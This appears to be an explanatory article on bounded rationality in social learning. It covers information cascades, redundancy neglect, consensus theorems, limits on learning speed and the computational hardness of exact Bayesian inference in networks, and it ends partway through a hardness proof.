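# Bounded rationality in learning from neighbours' actions

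## What a neighbour's action reveals

Social learning, in economics, is the process by which people revise their beliefs after watching others act. A farmer checks what a neighbour has planted before trying a new seed, and a visitor to a strange town picks the fuller of two restaurants. Most models of social learning descend from work of the early 1990s. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), sets out their shared starting point, which is that many people with independent pieces of evidence would come close to certainty if they pooled them. Usually they see only one another's choices, and a choice reveals much less than the chooser knew. It may also depend heavily on other people's earlier choices, some of which the observer did not see.

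To interpret a neighbour's choice correctly, a person has to work out how the neighbour came to make it, which can take a lot of calculation. Economists use "bounded rationality" to mean decision-making with limited knowledge, time and computing power. Researchers have proposed several simpler rules to try to describe how people with these limits learn from their neighbours.

### State, signal and log-odds

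The *state* is the unknown fact that everyone is trying to learn. In the simplest models it is either 1 (the new seed is better than the old one) or 0 (it is not), and the two are equally likely at first. Each *agent*, or decision maker, receives a *private signal*, a piece of evidence about the state that no other agent sees. In the examples below, a signal is 0 or 1 and matches the state 70% of the time, and agents' signals are independent given the state. The agent then takes an *action*. When there are two options and agents care only about being right, the best action is to choose the state they think more likely. A *neighbour* is an agent whose actions one can observe, and the network is the pattern of who observes whom. An agent may observe someone who does not observe them.

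Bayes' rule gives the correct change of belief in the face of evidence. It is easiest to use in the form of odds: the odds on state 1 after some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of that evidence in state 1 over its probability in state 0. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + ln [ P(evidence | state 1) / P(evidence | state 0) ].

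Each independent signal of 1 with 70% accuracy adds ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, to the log-odds, and each signal of 0 subtracts the same amount. Opposite signals therefore cancel, and only the surplus matters. Starting from even odds, a surplus of one signal gives a belief of 70%, two signals 84.5%, and three signals 92.7%.

*Exact inference* means applying this rule to everything one has observed, including how each neighbour came to act. It assumes that the model is common knowledge, meaning that all agents know the network, the accuracy of the signals and that the others reason in the same way, and all know that the others know this.

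Models differ in when agents act. In the *sequential setting*, agents act once each, in order, after seeing some of the earlier actions. In the *repeated setting*, the same agents act every round and see what their neighbours did in earlier rounds. Some repeated models give each agent one signal at the start, and others give a new one every round. Nearly all repeated models assume that an agent picks the best action for the present round and ignores what others will learn from it.

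### The action as a coarse report

An observer who sees only that an agent chose 1 cannot tell whether the agent was 51% or 99% sure of state 1, since the agent would choose 1 in either case. How much information is lost depends on the available actions. In an example from Mossel and Tamuz's *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014), a trader's bid may reveal the value the trader puts on an asset, while in another market the trader's behaviour may reveal only whether the asset seems overpriced or underpriced. Models that differ only in the available actions can have widely different outcomes.

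Suppose the set of actions is rich, so that an agent may name any number between 0 and 1 and is penalised by the squared distance between that number and the state. The best number is then the agent's probability for state 1, and a neighbour can infer the agent's belief exactly from the action. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues shows that this inference easily fails. If the permitted numbers are capped at 3/4, for example, everyone with a belief above 3/4 names 3/4. Adding options doesn't always help either, since an attractive middle option can draw in agents who would otherwise have followed their own signals.

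A choice between two options can fully reveal an agent's signal if the observer knows the agent had no other information. It can reveal less if the agent had also seen a neighbour's choice. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, compare two arrangements of three agents who act in turn, with signals that are 90% accurate and a convention that agents choose 0 when the odds are even. In both arrangements, the third agent sees the first two agents' choices. If the second agent has not seen the first agent's choice, both choices match the agents' signals, so the third agent can infer those signals. If the second agent has seen the first choose 0, the second also chooses 0 regardless of its own signal, because a signal of 1 only makes the odds even. The second agent's choice then gives the third agent no information. When the three signals are 0,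 1 and 1, the third agent chooses 1 in the first arrangement but 0 in the second, even though the signals together favour 1.

### Herds and cascades

In a queue where everyone sees all the earlier choices, this loss can become total. In the version that Bikhchandani and colleagues use, Ann acts first and follows her signal. Bob sees her choice and so knows her signal. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same choice; if it disagrees, the evidence balances, and by assumption he follows his own signal. Carol, who is third, can therefore infer both signals. Suppose that Ann and Bob both chose 1. Carol then knows of two signals for 1, so even if her own is 0, the majority still favours 1. She chooses 1 whatever her signal. Dan, who is next, therefore learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same decision that she did and also chooses 1, as does everyone after him.

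Carol is in an *information cascade*, meaning that her best action does not depend on her private signal. A *herd* is a run of identical actions that never ends. The cascade in this queue produces a herd, but a herd can also form without a cascade. If signals can be arbitrarily strong, nobody is ever in a cascade, because a strong enough signal could always change an agent's mind. Yet from some point on everyone takes the same action, and it is the right one.

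Cascades begin early. If Ann and Bob disagree, their signals cancel and Carol starts afresh, so each successive pair of agents has a new chance to start a cascade. If each signal is right 70% of the time, a pair agrees with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is about 1.3%, and on average only about 3.5 people act on their own evidence before one begins. The cascade is correct with probability 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%, which is the confidence that two agreeing signals justify. This probability doesn't rise as the queue grows, whereas a majority vote of 101 such signals would be right more than 99.99% of the time. The order of arrival also matters more than it should. Signals arriving in the order 1, 1, 0, 0 lead everyone to choose 1, but the same signals in the order 0, 0, 1, 1 lead everyone to choose 0.

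The figure of 84.5% depends on what Bob does when his evidence balances. In the original model, from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), an agent in that position tosses a coin. Under this rule Bob sometimes joins Ann against his own signal, so his agreement with her is weaker evidence, and the chance of the right cascade at 70% accuracy drops to about 75%. Carol must know which rule Bob uses to judge how much she can learn from his choice.

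*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people choosing in turn between two restaurants, one of which general opinion favours by 51 to 49. Ninety-nine of them have private signals in favour of the other restaurant, but the one dissenter chooses first and goes to the favourite. The second person's signal cancels the first one's, so the slight general preference decides, and the second person goes to the favourite too. Because the second person would have done so with either signal, the choice gives the third person no new information, and the same reasoning leads everyone else to the favourite, which is almost certainly the worse restaurant. If the second person had followed their own signal, the third and everyone after would have had the evidence to choose the better one. Each person makes the best choice given the evidence they have, but later people are worse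 off because the choices from the second person onward don't reveal private signals.

A cascade is fragile for the same reason. It rests on a surplus of about two signals, so in Ann and Bob's queue, one opposing public report as accurate as a private signal is enough for the next person's own signal to affect their choice again.

### Three agents in a line

Inference is simple in the queue because each person acts once and sees all earlier actions. It is harder when neither condition holds, even with three people. Suppose agents A, B and C stand in a line, where B sees both of the others but A and C see only B. Each receives one private signal at the start that is 70% accurate, and they then act in rounds. Anyone in doubt follows their own signal.

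In the first round, each agent has only its own signal to act on, so its action reveals that signal. B then effectively knows all three signals and follows the majority in the second round. A knows that B will do this and knows its own first action, but has not seen C's. A therefore has to infer what it can about C's signal from B's second action.

Suppose first that A's signal was 0 and that B chose 1 in the first round, so A's evidence is evenly balanced. If C saw 0, B has learned of two 0s and one 1 and will switch to 0. If C saw 1, B will stay at 1. So when B stays at 1, A can conclude that C saw 1. A now knows of one 0 and two 1s, and the exact belief in state 1 is 70%. B's choice is informative because B stayed at 1 despite A's contrary action. Had B switched, A would have inferred that C saw 0 and arrived at 30%.

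Suppose instead that A and B both saw 1. B then has a majority for 1 whatever C saw, and chooses 1 again in the second round, so A cannot rule out either signal for C. B's repeated 1 has a likelihood ratio of 1, and A's belief should stay at 84.5%, the level given by two agreeing signals. An agent who treats the repeat as a third independent signal reaches 92.7%.

When A and B start out in agreement, they are wrong 15.5% of the time, but A's inflated belief of 92.7% implies an error rate of only 7.3%. If A then received two new independent signals for 0, the exact belief would fall to 50% but the inflated one only to 70%, so A would stay with 1 even though the evidence would be evenly balanced. If A kept counting each repeat of B's action as new evidence, ten rounds of B choosing 1 would push A's belief above 99.99%, although A would have learned of only two signals. *Redundancy neglect*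 is counting several actions as separate evidence when they draw on the same signals, and *naive inference* is the rule of treating every action as if it rested on the actor's private signal alone.

Naive inference does no harm when A and B disagree, because B's second action then matches C's signal. Counting B's two 1s against A's own 0 gives 70%, and counting one 1 and one 0 from B alongside that 0 gives 30%, both of which are exact. The error arises only when A and B agree, which happens 58% of the time. An agent who tried to avoid it with a rule of thumb, such as ignoring all repeats, would go wrong when they disagree, because a repeat is then the only information A will get about C.

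A lists the possible signals, works out what each combination would have led B to do, and strikes out those that do not fit. This is a simple case of what Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups Is Hard*, call iterated elimination of infeasible signals. They point out that the first two rounds are easy on any network when signals are two-valued, because first actions match the signals and second actions need only the sum of the neighbours' log-odds. From the third round onwards, an agent must allow for what the neighbours saw, and for what those neighbours' own neighbours saw before that. In a line of three, A has one unseen person to think about, but the number of combinations doubles with each further agent, and the general problem is computationally hard.

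### What to ask of a shortcut

A shortcut replaces this elimination of cases with something easier, and the natural way to judge it is by what the group ends up doing. Mossel and Tamuz distinguish convergence, in which each agent settles on an action, from agreement, in which all the agents settle on the same action, and from learning, in which they settle on the correct one. A group may agree and be wrong, like the diners in the worse restaurant. Speed also matters. Sadler remarks in *Social Learning*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, that a consensus may be irrelevant if it takes too long to arrive.

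Agents who use exact inference never do worse by watching others than they would have done alone, because they could disregard the others if watching them didn't help. Agents who use a shortcut may do worse.

With exact inference, the line of three does well on all these counts. By the third round, all three agents take the action that the majority of signals favours. That action is right 78.4% of the time, the best possible with three signals, compared with 70% for an agent alone. Their beliefs may still not reflect all three signals, because A never learns what C saw if A and B agree from the start. Larger groups use their information less well. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies exact reasoners who receive a new signal every round and see all the others' actions. With normally distributed signals, a group of any size that sees only actions learns more slowly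 in the long run than four people who share their signals, so a group of n uses at most 4/n of its information. The agents' early actions create a consensus that keeps them from acting on their own evidence for long stretches, even when nearly all of that evidence points the other way. Laboratory results in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) fit this pattern. Participants learned faster from other people's signals than from their actions, and larger groups learned no faster than smaller ones when they could see only actions.

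Harel and colleagues' comparison with four people suggests a general unit of account. Many rules for learning from neighbours, exact or not, leave an agent with a view that is a weighted sum of the log-odds of everyone's private signals. The weight on a given agent's signal is that agent's *influence*. Equal weights make the best use of equally good signals. The *effective number of signals* states how far an unequal weighting falls short of that, by giving the number of equally weighted independent signals that would be just as accurate:

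effective number = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

The formula holds because the parts of the signals that point to the truth add up in proportion to the weights, while the variances of the random errors, which are independent, add up in proportion to the squares of the weights. Accuracy depends on the square of the combined signal divided by the combined variance. For n equal weights this ratio is n times that of a single signal, and doubling every weight leaves it unchanged.

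Three signals with weights 2, 1 and 1 have an effective number of 16/6, or about 2.7, so counting one signal twice loses a third of a signal. Larger groups can lose more. Ten people with equal influence have an effective number of ten, but this falls to 3.6 if one person has half the influence and the other nine share the rest equally. The equivalence is exact for normally distributed signals. For two-valued signals it is only a good approximation, because vote totals are discrete. If each signal is right 70% of the time and ties are settled by a coin toss, a vote with weights 2, 1 and 1 is right 74.2% of the time, between the 70% for two equally weighted signals and the 78.4% for three.

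Dasaratha and He (2019), in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, give an example where even exact inference loses information. Agent 1 acts first, agents 2 and 3 each see agent 1, and agent 4 sees agents 2 and 3 but not agent 1. Each action fully reveals the agent's belief, so no information is lost through coarse actions. But agent 1's signal reaches agent 4 through both neighbours, and agent 4 cannot tell how much of their beliefs comes from it. Agent 4 does best by giving each neighbour's log-odds a weight of 2/3, which puts weights of 4/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1 on the four private signals. The square of the weights' sum is 121/9 and the sum of their squares is 33/9, so agent 4's belief is worth 121/33 = 11/3 signals, or about 3.67 out of 4. If agent 4 had also seen agent 1's action, it could have recovered all four signals by subtracting agent 1's log-odds once from the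 total.

A naive agent in the same position would add the two neighbours' log-odds at full weight, giving the signals weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1. The effective number of signals is then 25/7, or 3.57, only slightly below the exact 3.67. But the naive agent is, on average, as confident as someone who has seen five independent signals.

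## The case for exact inference as the standard

Exact inference is a lot to expect of anybody, and the case for assuming it rests mostly on its advantages for modelling. A modeller who assumes a rule of thumb has to choose one from many, and a different choice might lead to a different conclusion. Mossel and Tamuz report the complaint that even simple rules leave enough freedom to reverse-engineer any result. Exact inference removes most of that freedom, because once the modeller has fixed the signals, the network and the available actions, Bayes' rule determines what everyone does, apart from ties. Defenders of rules of thumb also appeal to simplicity, since assuming that people follow a simple rule is weaker than assuming that they calculate without error.

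Exact reasoners also adapt to their situation. In Noguchi and colleagues' example, the third agent disregards a second 0 if the agent who chose it had seen the first. A rule that gives every neighbour a fixed weight would not make this adjustment.

Exact inference is also useful as a benchmark. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, value it as a way to tell how far a group's failure to learn comes from a lack of patience or rationality. If exact reasoners would also have failed in the same network, better reasoning could not have prevented the group's failure. All this holds even if the calculation is too long for anyone to finish.

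### Why exact reasoners agree

Gale and Kariv (2003), in *Bayesian learning in social networks*, asked whether exact reasoners who act repeatedly in a network would keep their early differences. If the network is suitably connected, everyone settles on the same action within a finite time, though their beliefs may still differ. In the line of three, for example, if A and B saw 1 and C saw 0, B and C end up 70% confident in 1, while A stays at 84.5%.

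The proof relies on imitation. An agent's expected payoff cannot fall from one round to the next, because the agent keeps all its old evidence. It also cannot be lower than a neighbour's expected payoff in the previous round, because the agent saw the neighbour's action and could copy it. In a *strongly connected* network, a chain of observation leads from every agent to every other. If A observes B, then A does at least as well as B in the long run, and B does at least as well as A because a chain also leads from B back to A. Everyone's long-run expected payoff is therefore the same. Suppose that A nevertheless settles on 1 and B on 0, and that A's evidence strictly favours 1. Averaged over all cases, A would then earn more than it could by copying B, and so more than B, which contradicts the equality.

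Neighbours can thus disagree for ever only if they are indifferent between the two actions. This can happen with two-valued signals. If two agents who see each other start with opposite signals, each soon knows both signals and has a belief of exactly 50%. If each follows its own signal when indifferent, they choose differently for ever.

Mossel and Tamuz credit the theorem to Gale and Kariv but note an error in the original proof, which Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille corrected. In *Informational externalities and emergence of consensus* (2009), they also allowed for agents who look ahead. Such an agent might choose the worse action today to learn more from the others' responses, and they proved that this motive eventually disappears. They later corrected the condition for one of their results in *Corrigendum to "Informational externalities and emergence of consensus"* (2024).

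### From agreement to the right answer

Agreement on an action does not imply learning. Gale and Kariv asked whether the common action would be the one that all the signals together support, and saw "no reason why this should be the case".

Mossel and Tamuz prove that when signals are independent given the state, agents who agree on beliefs as well as on actions hold the probability they would have reached by pooling every signal. The argument starts from all the combinations of signals that lead to one particular common belief. Each agent's belief already takes its own signal into account, so across these combinations the agent's private log-odds are uncorrelated with the pooled belief. The sum of all the agents' log-odds is therefore uncorrelated with it too. But the pooled belief is an increasing function of that sum, and a quantity that varies cannot be uncorrelated with an increasing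 function of itself. The sum must be the same for all these combinations, so the common belief reveals it.

When actions reveal beliefs, exact reasoners who observe each other repeatedly in a strongly connected network eventually learn as much as if they had pooled their signals. This requires the signals to be independent given the state. Suppose that two agents each see a different fair coin toss, and the state is whether the two tosses differ. Neither toss alone gives any information about the state, so both agents report a probability of 50% forever, although the two tosses together determine the state.

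Agreement on actions guarantees less. Mossel and Tamuz imagine a Senate of 100 people, each with a signal that is right two times in three. Everyone in a much larger population knows the Senate's best collective decision and their own signal. One signal is never enough to outweigh the Senate, so all agree with it. The Senate is wrong about three times in ten thousand, however large the population is. If signals are *unbounded*, meaning that a signal can bring an agent arbitrarily close to certainty, a wrong consensus becomes ever less likely as the population grows, because a large population contains some people with very strong signals, and they rarely end up on the wrong side.

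Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2018), in *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, proved that a group can learn from actions even when signals are bounded. In their model, each agent receives one signal at the start and then acts repeatedly. The theorem requires that observation be mutual, so that any two agents either see each other or neither sees the other. It also requires that no single strength of initial belief have positive probability, which excludes two-valued signals and the ties they cause. An initial belief distributed continuously between 30% and 70% would qualify. Under these conditions, the probability that all agents settle on the correct action approaches one as the group grows, on any connected network.

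The proof's main idea is that agents in distant parts of a large network settle on their actions almost independently, because they rely on different signals. Let p be the probability, in a given state, that the common action is wrong. The chance that two distant agents are both wrong is close to p × p. But they take the same action, so this chance is also p. Only 0 and 1 satisfy p = p², and p cannot be 1 in either state, because agents would then do no better than a coin toss and could improve by following their own signals. The full proof needs much work on limits of networks to make "distant" and "almost" precise.

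Mutual observation prevents a small group from influencing everyone without observing them in return. In the counterexample of Mossel and colleagues, five members of a royal family see one another, the public see the royals and their own immediate neighbours, and one royal sees one commoner. The network is strongly connected, yet if each signal is 70% accurate, all five royals start out wrong about once in 410 cases, and the whole public then follows them, however large it is. Seeing one commoner does not correct the royals, because a single opposing signal cannot outweigh five.

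### Learning in a queue with a partial view

Each agent in the sequential setting acts only once, so learning there means that the probability that the nth agent chooses correctly approaches one as n grows. Smith and Sørensen showed in 2000 that, when everyone sees all earlier actions, this happens if and only if signals are unbounded. Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, extended the analysis to cases where each agent sees only some predecessors, possibly chosen at random.

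Their condition on the network is mild. They call a finite group excessively influential if infinitely many later agents have at least some fixed positive chance of seeing nobody outside it. Learning is impossible if such a group exists, but otherwise unbounded signals are enough. With such signals, people learn even if each sees only the person just ahead, or one predecessor drawn at random. In one family of random networks, agent n sees each predecessor with probability A/(n − 1)^C, and learning occurs if C is below 1 but not if it is 1 or more. At C = 1 people see A predecessors on average, and if A is 3, about 5% of them see nobody and have only their own signals to go on, however long the queue becomes.

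The proof again starts from imitation. An agent who sees one predecessor can copy that person and be right equally often. But sometimes the agent's own signal is strong enough to justify overruling the predecessor, so the agent does strictly better. As long as the predecessor's chance of error stays above a given level, the improvement has a minimum size, so along a long chain of observation the chance of error falls towards zero. Seeing several predecessors does no harm, since the agent could ignore all but one.

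The improvements can stop when signals are bounded. Suppose signals are 70% accurate and each person sees only the choice of the person just ahead. The second person's signal either agrees with the first person's choice or conflicts with it, leaving a tie, so the second person is right 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 70% of the time, no better than the first. The third person faces the same problem, and so everyone in the queue is right 70% of the time. Acemoglu and colleagues show that bounded signals prevent learning in most familiar networks.

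They also found an exception, in which agent n sees nobody with probability 1/n and otherwise sees everyone. Only about fourteen of the first million agents act alone, but the number grows without limit, so independent evidence never stops arriving. The chance that agent n acts alone goes to zero as n grows, so nearly everyone benefits from that evidence. If the agents who acted alone held fixed places in the queue, such as the prime-numbered places, the queue would not learn in this sense, because the agents in those places would keep making mistakes.

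Exact inference changes how prominent people affect learning. In several models where people use rules of thumb, a few people whom everyone sees can prevent learning. Exact reasoners with unbounded signals learn even if everyone sees agent 1, provided each also sees, say, one random predecessor. They know that agent 1's action has influenced everyone, so they adjust the weight they give it.

### A limit on speed

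These theorems describe the long run, which exact reasoners may take a very long time to reach. When agents receive a new signal every round, each would eventually find the truth even without neighbours, so the important question is how fast they learn. The probability of a mistake after t rounds falls roughly as e^(−rt), where r is the speed of learning. A group of n people who shared their signals would learn n times as fast as one person.

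Harel and colleagues obtained their limit, four people's worth of normally distributed signals, by studying how long a wrong consensus lasts. Suppose that the state is 1 but everyone has chosen 0 so far. An agent will choose 1 only if its private log-odds for 1 exceed a threshold equal to the evidence for 0 implied by the others' choices. The threshold is the same for everyone and rises by q per round. Suppose also that, in state 1, the chance of one agent's private log-odds staying below the threshold for t rounds falls as e^(−ct). In state 0 they are likely to stay below it, so each neighbour who keeps choosing 0 adds about c per round to the log-odds for 0, and q = (n − 1)c. The signals are independent given the state, so the chance that all n agents still choose 0 in state 1 falls as e^(−nct). The rate nc equals q × n/(n − 1), which is barely more than q in a large group.

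Adding people therefore doesn't help much. There are more potential dissenters, but each needs stronger evidence to dissent, and these effects nearly cancel. Also, q cannot exceed the average growth in private log-odds per round, because people would normally stay under such a bar in state 1 too, and the others would learn nothing from it. For normal signals, this average is exactly four times the speed at which one person learns alone.

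The loss can also start early. Harel and colleagues studied larger and larger groups in which each round's signals together always carried as much information as one normal signal with a mean of 1 or −1 and a variance of 1. As the group grows, it becomes almost certain that everyone copies the first round's majority in every round from the second up to any fixed date. That majority is right about 79% of the time. If people shared their signals, they would be right 84% of the time in the first round and 98% by the fourth.

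In that model, everyone sees everyone else's actions. Huang and colleagues dropped this assumption and showed that in any strongly connected network, whether agents are patient or impatient, the speed of learning is at most twice the log-odds of the strongest possible signal. If signals are 90% accurate, the limit is 2 ln 9, or about 4.4, compared with 0.51 for one person learning alone. A thousand people who see their neighbours' actions therefore learn no faster than ten who share signals, and at least 99% of their information is wasted. If signals are 70% accurate, the limit is a little over nineteen times one person's speed.

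Huang and colleagues argue by contradiction. Because agents can imitate their neighbours, all agents in such a network learn at the same speed. If this speed were above the limit, neighbours' actions would in time provide far stronger evidence than anyone's private signals could. Everyone would then ignore their own signals, actions would carry no new information, and learning could not have been so fast. Huang and colleagues also calculated exact error rates for agents on a long line over the first ten rounds, for several signal accuracies between 60% and 90%. In every round the agents did worse than five people who pool their signals.

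*The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) proves that in any network, some agent's learning speed stays below a bound of the same kind whatever strategies the agents follow, including rules of thumb and centrally planned strategies. The limit therefore does not arise only because each agent chooses what is best for itself rather than what is most informative to others. Coordination does help up to a point, since in a large enough strongly connected network, suitable strategies let every agent learn faster than it would alone.

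### Sources that an observer cannot separate

Even when actions reveal beliefs, information can be lost if neighbours share a source that the observer cannot see. In the four-agent example of Dasaratha and He, the last agent loses a third of a signal this way. The loss is much larger with more neighbours. Suppose that 100 people each see the action of the same source, and a final observer sees the 100 but not the source. The observer's best rule gives each neighbour's log-odds a weight of 2/101, and the resulting belief is worth 4.96 signals out of the 102 available.

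The observer's information is worth less than five signals, however many neighbours there are. The average of the neighbours' log-odds is the source's log-odds plus the average of the log-odds from their own signals. As the number of neighbours grows, averaging removes their individual errors but not the source's error, which they all share. In the limit, the average is twice as strong as one signal and has the same random error, so it is worth 2², or four, signals. The observer's own signal makes five. If the source had not influenced the neighbours, the observer would have had 101 signals.

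Figures like these show how to keep accounts for a shortcut. An observer who naively added up all 100 neighbours' log-odds would end up with an effective number of 4.0. Set against the 102 signals that existed, the naive rule seems to have destroyed nearly everything. Yet exact inference would have kept only 4.96, so the rule is to blame for about one signal and the network for the other 97. (The naive observer would also be wildly overconfident, which is a separate charge.)

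To compare networks, Dasaratha and He define *aggregative efficiency* as the number of signals a late agent's belief is worth, divided by the number of signals received so far, in the limit of a long queue. They calculate it for people who arrive in generations of K and see everyone in the generation before. Each generation eventually adds the equivalent of only 2 − 1/K signals to what its successors know. For K = 10 that is 1.9 signals out of ten, an efficiency of 19%, and for K = 100 the efficiency is about 2%. Letting people see several past generations raises the gain to at most four signals per generation. The exact formula requires a symmetric pattern of observation, and some members of some asymmetric networks do better.

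Real networks lie between these extremes. Dasaratha and He ran their model on Facebook friendships at 100 college campuses and found that exact reasoners would keep between 26% and 75% of the signals, depending largely on how tightly friends cluster. Their calculation assumes that every student knows the whole network, which overstates what real students know.

### An extra link that does harm

The remaining loss comes from too much observation. Noguchi and colleagues' two networks differ by one link. Agent 2 sees agent 1 in the *complete network* but not in the *star network*, while agent 3 sees both of them in both networks.

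With signals that are 90% accurate, agent 3 is right 97.2% of the time in the star network, where it can follow the majority of three signals. In the complete network, where agent 2 also observes agent 1, agents 2 and 3 both choose 0 if agent 1 does. If agents 1 and 2 both choose 1, agent 3 also chooses 1, and if they choose 1 and then 0, agent 3 follows its own signal. Agent 3 is therefore right 98.1% of the time in state 0 but only 89.1% of the time in state 1, or 93.6% on average. The added link lowers agent 3's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points and leaves agent 2's unchanged at 90%.

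The harm in this small case depends on the convention that agents choose 0 when the odds are even. If agent 2 instead followed its own signal at even odds, its choice would always match its signal and the two networks would do equally well. In a longer queue, though, this rule would not prevent cascades.

Sparse networks are not always better either. Noguchi and colleagues change the signals so that one rare signal proves that the state is 1. In state 1 an agent receives this proof 10% of the time, an ordinary signal for 1 80% of the time and a signal for 0 10% of the time. In state 0 an agent receives the ordinary signal for 1 60% of the time and the signal for 0 40% of the time. In the complete network, if agent 1 chooses 0 and agent 2 then chooses 1, agent 2 must have had proof, so agent 3 can safely choose 1. In the star network agent 3 cannot tell proof from an ordinary signal. Agent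 3 now chooses correctly 77.05% of the time in the complete network and 76.6% in the star. They also prove that any pattern of links among the earlier agents can be the best one for the last agent, given suitable signals and prior beliefs, as long as the last agent sees everybody.

The best choice for each agent need not be best for those who come after. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) studies this conflict in a queue with unbounded signals. Everyone eventually chooses correctly, but the expected total number of mistakes can be infinite. This happens, for instance, when the belief based on an agent's signal alone is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because signals strong enough to overturn a wrong herd are then too rare. A planner cannot fix this by deciding what each agent may see of the past, since precise information leads agents to disregard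 their own signals and vague information leads them to make more mistakes. Subsidies for going against the herd can work, and the planner may end up paying very little, but must be ready to offer large sums to infinitely many people.

A planner who could dictate how agents respond to their signals would succeed without subsidies, at least when the extremes of the signals are regular enough. A group can therefore do better than it does with exact inference, and a shortcut that makes people rely more on their own evidence could achieve this. In the complete network, if agent 2 ignored agent 1, agent 2 would still be right 90% of the time, and agent 3, knowing this, would be right 97.2% of the time instead of 93.6%.

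## The case that exact inference cannot be carried out

The results on exact inference describe what agents would do if they could finish the calculation. Economists had long suspected that people in a network could not finish it, and cited this as a reason to study simpler rules. Hazła and colleagues knew of no earlier rigorous argument for this when they set out to prove it. Their proof covers the repeated setting, in which each agent receives one private signal at the start.

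### Why the third round is harder

Inference is easy in the first two rounds because people's first actions reveal their signals. From the third round on, an observer has to interpret actions that depend on several people's signals, and one person's signal can reach the observer by two routes.

Suppose that A sees B and C, B sees D and E, and C sees E and F. Signals are 70% accurate, and to keep the case simple everyone announces an exact belief instead of choosing 0 or 1. A learns B's and C's signals from their first announcements. B's second announcement adds D's and E's log-odds to B's own, so A can subtract B's part and find the surplus of 1s over 0s among D's and E's signals. A can find the surplus for E and F from C's second announcement in the same way. A wants the surplus for D, E and F together, but cannot just add the two surpluses because both include E's signal.

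If both reports show a surplus of two, then D, E and F all saw 1, and the right total is three, or 3/4 of the sum of the reports. If one report shows two and the other zero, the right total is one, or half the sum. No fixed weight on the reports is correct in both cases, so A has to work through the possible signals. Adding a link from A to E would remove the problem, because A would then know what to subtract.

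### Crossing out patterns

The same reasoning works in any network. This is the iterated elimination of infeasible signals, and Kanoria and Tamuz (2018), in *Efficient Bayesian Social Learning on Trees*, describe it as keeping a long list and crossing out entries. In each round, an agent does the following:

1. It takes the list of all patterns of private signals that it has not yet ruled out. At the start, these are all the patterns that agree with its own signal.
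2. For each pattern, it works out what each neighbour would have done in the previous round if that pattern were the true one.
3. It crosses out every pattern that predicts an action different from the one it saw.
4. It adds up the probabilities of the remaining patterns, once for state 1 and once for state 0. The ratio of the two sums gives the odds.

With two-valued signals and n agents, A's list starts with 2ⁿ⁻¹ patterns of the other agents' signals. The second step multiplies the work, because A has to reconstruct other agents' lists separately for each pattern on its list. To predict B's action under a given pattern, A has to know which patterns would remain on B's list if that pattern were true. That depends on what B's neighbours would have done, which in turn depends on their lists.

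For n agents, two states and two actions, Hazła and colleagues put the total at no more than about n² × 2²ⁿ⁻¹ × 4 operations. For ten agents this bound is about 200 million, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. For fifty agents it is about 6 × 10³³, which would take a machine doing a billion billion operations a second 200 million years.

In the early rounds, A can have fewer signal patterns to consider, because only people close enough to have affected what A has seen so far matter. But if everyone has five neighbours and the network has no loops, 425 people are within four steps of A, and their signals can form 2⁴²⁵ patterns.

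### What it means for a problem to be hard

Showing that one method is slow does not prove that no faster method exists. For most problems of this kind, nobody can prove that outright, so computer scientists compare how hard the problems are relative to one another. They count a method as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

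*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked quickly, given the right evidence. For example, a timetable with no clashes may be hard to find but is easy to check. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method.

*#P* (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are, which can be hard even when finding one solution is easy. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical one is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. There is usually no short proof of the answer, because a winning strategy must include a response to every move the opponent might make. PSPACE-hard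 problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, and probably harder.

To prove that a problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem into it. Here that means designing a network and a history of observed actions in which an agent's correct action gives the answer to the hard problem.

### A network that contains a puzzle

The proof by Hazła and colleagues uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. A *vertex cover* is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line. It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a vertex cover with at most 85% of the points from graphs where every vertex cover needs at least 99.9% of them.

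The construction turns a map into a network by making each point an agent with a private signal. The signal is 1 with probability 0.4 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 0. Each line is also an agent. It has no useful signal of its own but sees what the agents at its two ends chose. If both chose 0, the line agent chooses 0. If they disagree, the evidence slightly favours state 1, because 0.4 × 0.6 is more than 0.3 × 0.7. A line agent therefore chooses 1 exactly when at least one of its ends saw 1.

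An observer sees the line agents but not the points. If all the line agents chose 1 in the second round, the points that saw 1 must form a vertex cover. To form a belief in the third round, the observer has to know which vertex covers the map allows. The exact belief in state 1 is 62.0% with three points joined in a triangle, and 57.7% if one of the three lines is missing.

In a map with n points, the observer's belief depends on how many points saw 1. If every cover contains at least 99.9% of the points, then at least that many saw 1, and the log-odds are at least 0.28724n. If some cover contains only 85% of the points, then for large n almost certainly no more than 99.8% of the points saw 1, and the log-odds are at most about 0.28680n. This is because, in state 1, the single pattern that matches the small cover has a probability of at least 0.42ⁿ, while all the patterns in which more than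 99.8% of points saw 1 have a combined probability of at most 0.41ⁿ. A similar gap holds in state 0.

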